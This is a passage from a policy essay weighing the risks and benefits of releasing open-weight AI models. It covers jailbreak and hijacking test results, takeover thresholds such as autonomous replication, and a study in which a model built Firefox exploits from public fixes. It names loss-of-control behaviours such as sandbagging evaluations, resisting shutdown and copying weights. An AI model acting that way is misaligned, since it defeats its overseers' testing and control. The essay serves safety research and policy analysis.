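Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful overall once models could either speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or replicate and adapt autonomously. A model that can do the latter copies itself to new machines and obtains what it needs to keep running without human help. Either capability would increase the takeover risk that the releases were supposed to reduce.

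He was less sure about a third level, at which models significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons instead of helping amateurs make known ones. Release would probably be bad there too, because deaths could far exceed 100,000 a year.

Developers may find it hard to tell when a model has reached one of these levels, because a model could perform badly on purpose during testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists several signs of a loss of control, including a model concealing its capabilities, sabotaging evaluations, resisting shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. Beam's developer rated this risk as limited, partly on the grounds that it could still measure the model's behaviour before release.

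### Who gains from safer defaults

Displacing less safe models mostly helps people who keep a model's defaults. Their agents, for example, are less likely to obey instructions hidden in an email. Releasing capability earlier helps people who strip out the safeguards. Safer defaults could help more when the alternatives are less safe. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, when it was among the best open models. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

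CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found a smaller gap. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building attacks without stating one. Someone planning an attack could therefore get help by not stating the purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

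*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on the protected versions of Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with the government's finding on GLM-5.2.

#### Why refusals overstate the benefit

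These comparisons probably overstate how useful displacement would be. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their providers run outside the model. An American laboratory that published its weights could not enforce those filters, so its open model would probably look less safe in these tests than its closed one does.

Displacement also depends on people choosing to switch, and misusers have little reason to. Someone the new model refuses can go back to GLM-5.2, which remains free to download. Better refusals limit people who use whatever model a company has built into its product, but they won't do much to stop a determined person from finding help elsewhere.

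Most of the benefit would therefore go to honest users, for whom resistance to hijacking matters more than refusals. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks in a simulated workspace with emails, calendars and documents, and none succeeded against it. When CAISI searched automatically for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open models but less time than the closed American ones. A better release could still improve on GLM-5.2's resistance, but by much less than the refusal results suggest.

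American models aren't necessarily safer either. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests agents over several turns of conversation. In scenarios about losing control of an AI system, every attack succeeded against OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3 Codex and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and against the open DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1. In scenarios about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the open Kimi K2.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 30%, compared with 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50% for GPT-5.3 Codex. If a company replaced Kimi with an open model that behaved like Codex, harm could increase.

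Nobody seems to have estimated the harm avoided per month in dollars or deaths. That would require knowing how often agents built on each open model get hijacked or cause damage in real use, and how much harm each incident does. Without that estimate, the condition gives a clear answer mainly when the time advance is close to zero, or when the capability is so dangerous that no realistic benefit could outweigh the harm.

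### What a few months can mean to defenders

Cybersecurity provides better evidence about the value of time, because defenders had early access to a powerful closed model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, participants used the model to find more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar strengths, followed in August.

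Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and better ways of directing them. If a laboratory had released an equally capable open model that month, attackers could have searched the same code while Mozilla was still repairing it.

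Firefox remained vulnerable despite the head start. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, and GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the fastest in 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

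The model failed against Google Chrome with the same approach, even after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers also spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including on preparing a realistic test environment, before they could repeat an attack for about $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox needed an additional, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

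Defenders can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and by delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, though Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. Organisations need warning to change how they release software, and closed models provided some. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. A strong open release shortens the time between such a warning and the day when anyone can build these attacks.

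A month's delay is worth something different in biology, where defences take years to build. It mostly means one less month of exposure.

#### What defenders gain from open models

Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. Defenders do use open models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

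Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defenses. Both could be right about different defenders. Mozilla can get a fix to its users within days, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that is hard to update.

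The defensive benefit of a new release is also limited to its improvement over models already available. Hugging Face could already use GLM-5.2, so a slightly better open model would have given it only a slightly better tool. A developer who counts only the misuse its release adds should also count only the defence it adds.

### When people think open release is acceptable

Much of the public argument is about the added harm per month.

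| Position | Part of the condition in dispute | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Added harm | It varies by model and field, so developers should have to test for it |
| AI Frontiers | Added harm, and what counts as a benefit | Estimates are too uncertain to justify restrictions, and openness has other large benefits |
| Özcan and colleagues | Added harm over time | It can fall as safeguards and defences improve |
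| Delangue | Added harm, after subtracting defence | Defenders gain a great deal from access |
| Greenblatt | Added harm, after subtracting safety research | Research may be worth more than the lives lost, up to certain capability levels |
| Hedlin | Share displaced and harm avoided | American models can win users and spread better safeguards |

#### Testing each model for dangerous capabilities

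In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release tests covering hacking, biology and alignment for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. In terms of the condition, regulators would assess each model's added harm, which would be near zero for a model without dangerous capabilities, whatever its time advance.

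Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would barely reduce the added harm. He acknowledges that his own proposal has a similar weakness, since testing has to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because they endanger it too.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of rules that entrench the largest companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies that signed the industry letter for open weights later that month. The signatories have commercial interests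 too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips used to run open models. These motives are a good reason to want independent tests, but they don't show whose estimate of the harm is right.

#### Open models at the frontier

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against keeping open models behind the best closed ones. It proposes that governments allow powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Those measures can come from outside AI, such as banks blocking suspicious payments or laboratories screening DNA orders.

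The essay changes the calculation by giving less weight to low-confidence harm estimates, which would reduce the influence of a figure like Greenblatt's. It also counts benefits that the condition leaves out, such as letting companies keep their data private and avoid depending on a few suppliers.

Low confidence is a weak reason to ignore an estimate, because the true harm could be higher as well as lower. If a capability is equally likely to cause no deaths a month or 16,600, the expected number is still 8,300. The essay is more persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof when a government wants to forbid something useful. But its claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages dates from August 2025, and it no longer holds for hacking after the Firefox study.

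The author does accept some checks. If necessary, governments could require developers of frontier models to get an outside evaluation and document their reasons for release. This is close to Amodei's proposal, except that the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

#### Waiting until defences are ready

Özcan and her co-authors would base release conditions on a model's capability and on how well society has prepared for it. More advanced models would face stricter conditions, and developers might eventually share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes. Meanwhile, power grid operators would strengthen their computer security and DNA suppliers would screen orders more rigorously. Papadatos thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly at all.

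Waiting can be better even for a release that passes the break-even test. Suppose a release would bring forward the capability in Greenblatt's estimate by three months. Also suppose that moving all use of less safe models to the released model would avoid 5,000 deaths a month, that a fifth of that use would move, and that the benefit would end in three years whatever the release date.

| Months the developer waits | Deaths from earlier capability | Deaths avoided by displacement | Net lives saved |
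|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 36,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 16,700 | 35,000 | 18,300 |
| 3 | 0 | 33,000 | 33,000 |

Releasing immediately saves lives overall, but waiting three months saves three times as many. Each month of waiting prevents 8,300 deaths but allows 1,000 that an immediate release would have prevented. In general, a developer whose release would still make the capability available earlier should wait as long as the added harm per month exceeds the share displaced times the harm avoided per month. Immediate release is much harder to justify by this test than by the break-even condition, because the test compares a month of harm with a month of benefit rather than years of it.

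The developer could also lose users by waiting, because people tend to keep the open model they already have and the release would no longer be ahead of its rivals. In this example, releasing immediately is the better choice only if the delay would cut the share displaced from 20% to below about 7%.

Axios reported that Z.ai planned to wait only two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is long enough to repair some software, but the attacks still worked in the Firefox study, which used GLM-5.3 after the wait.
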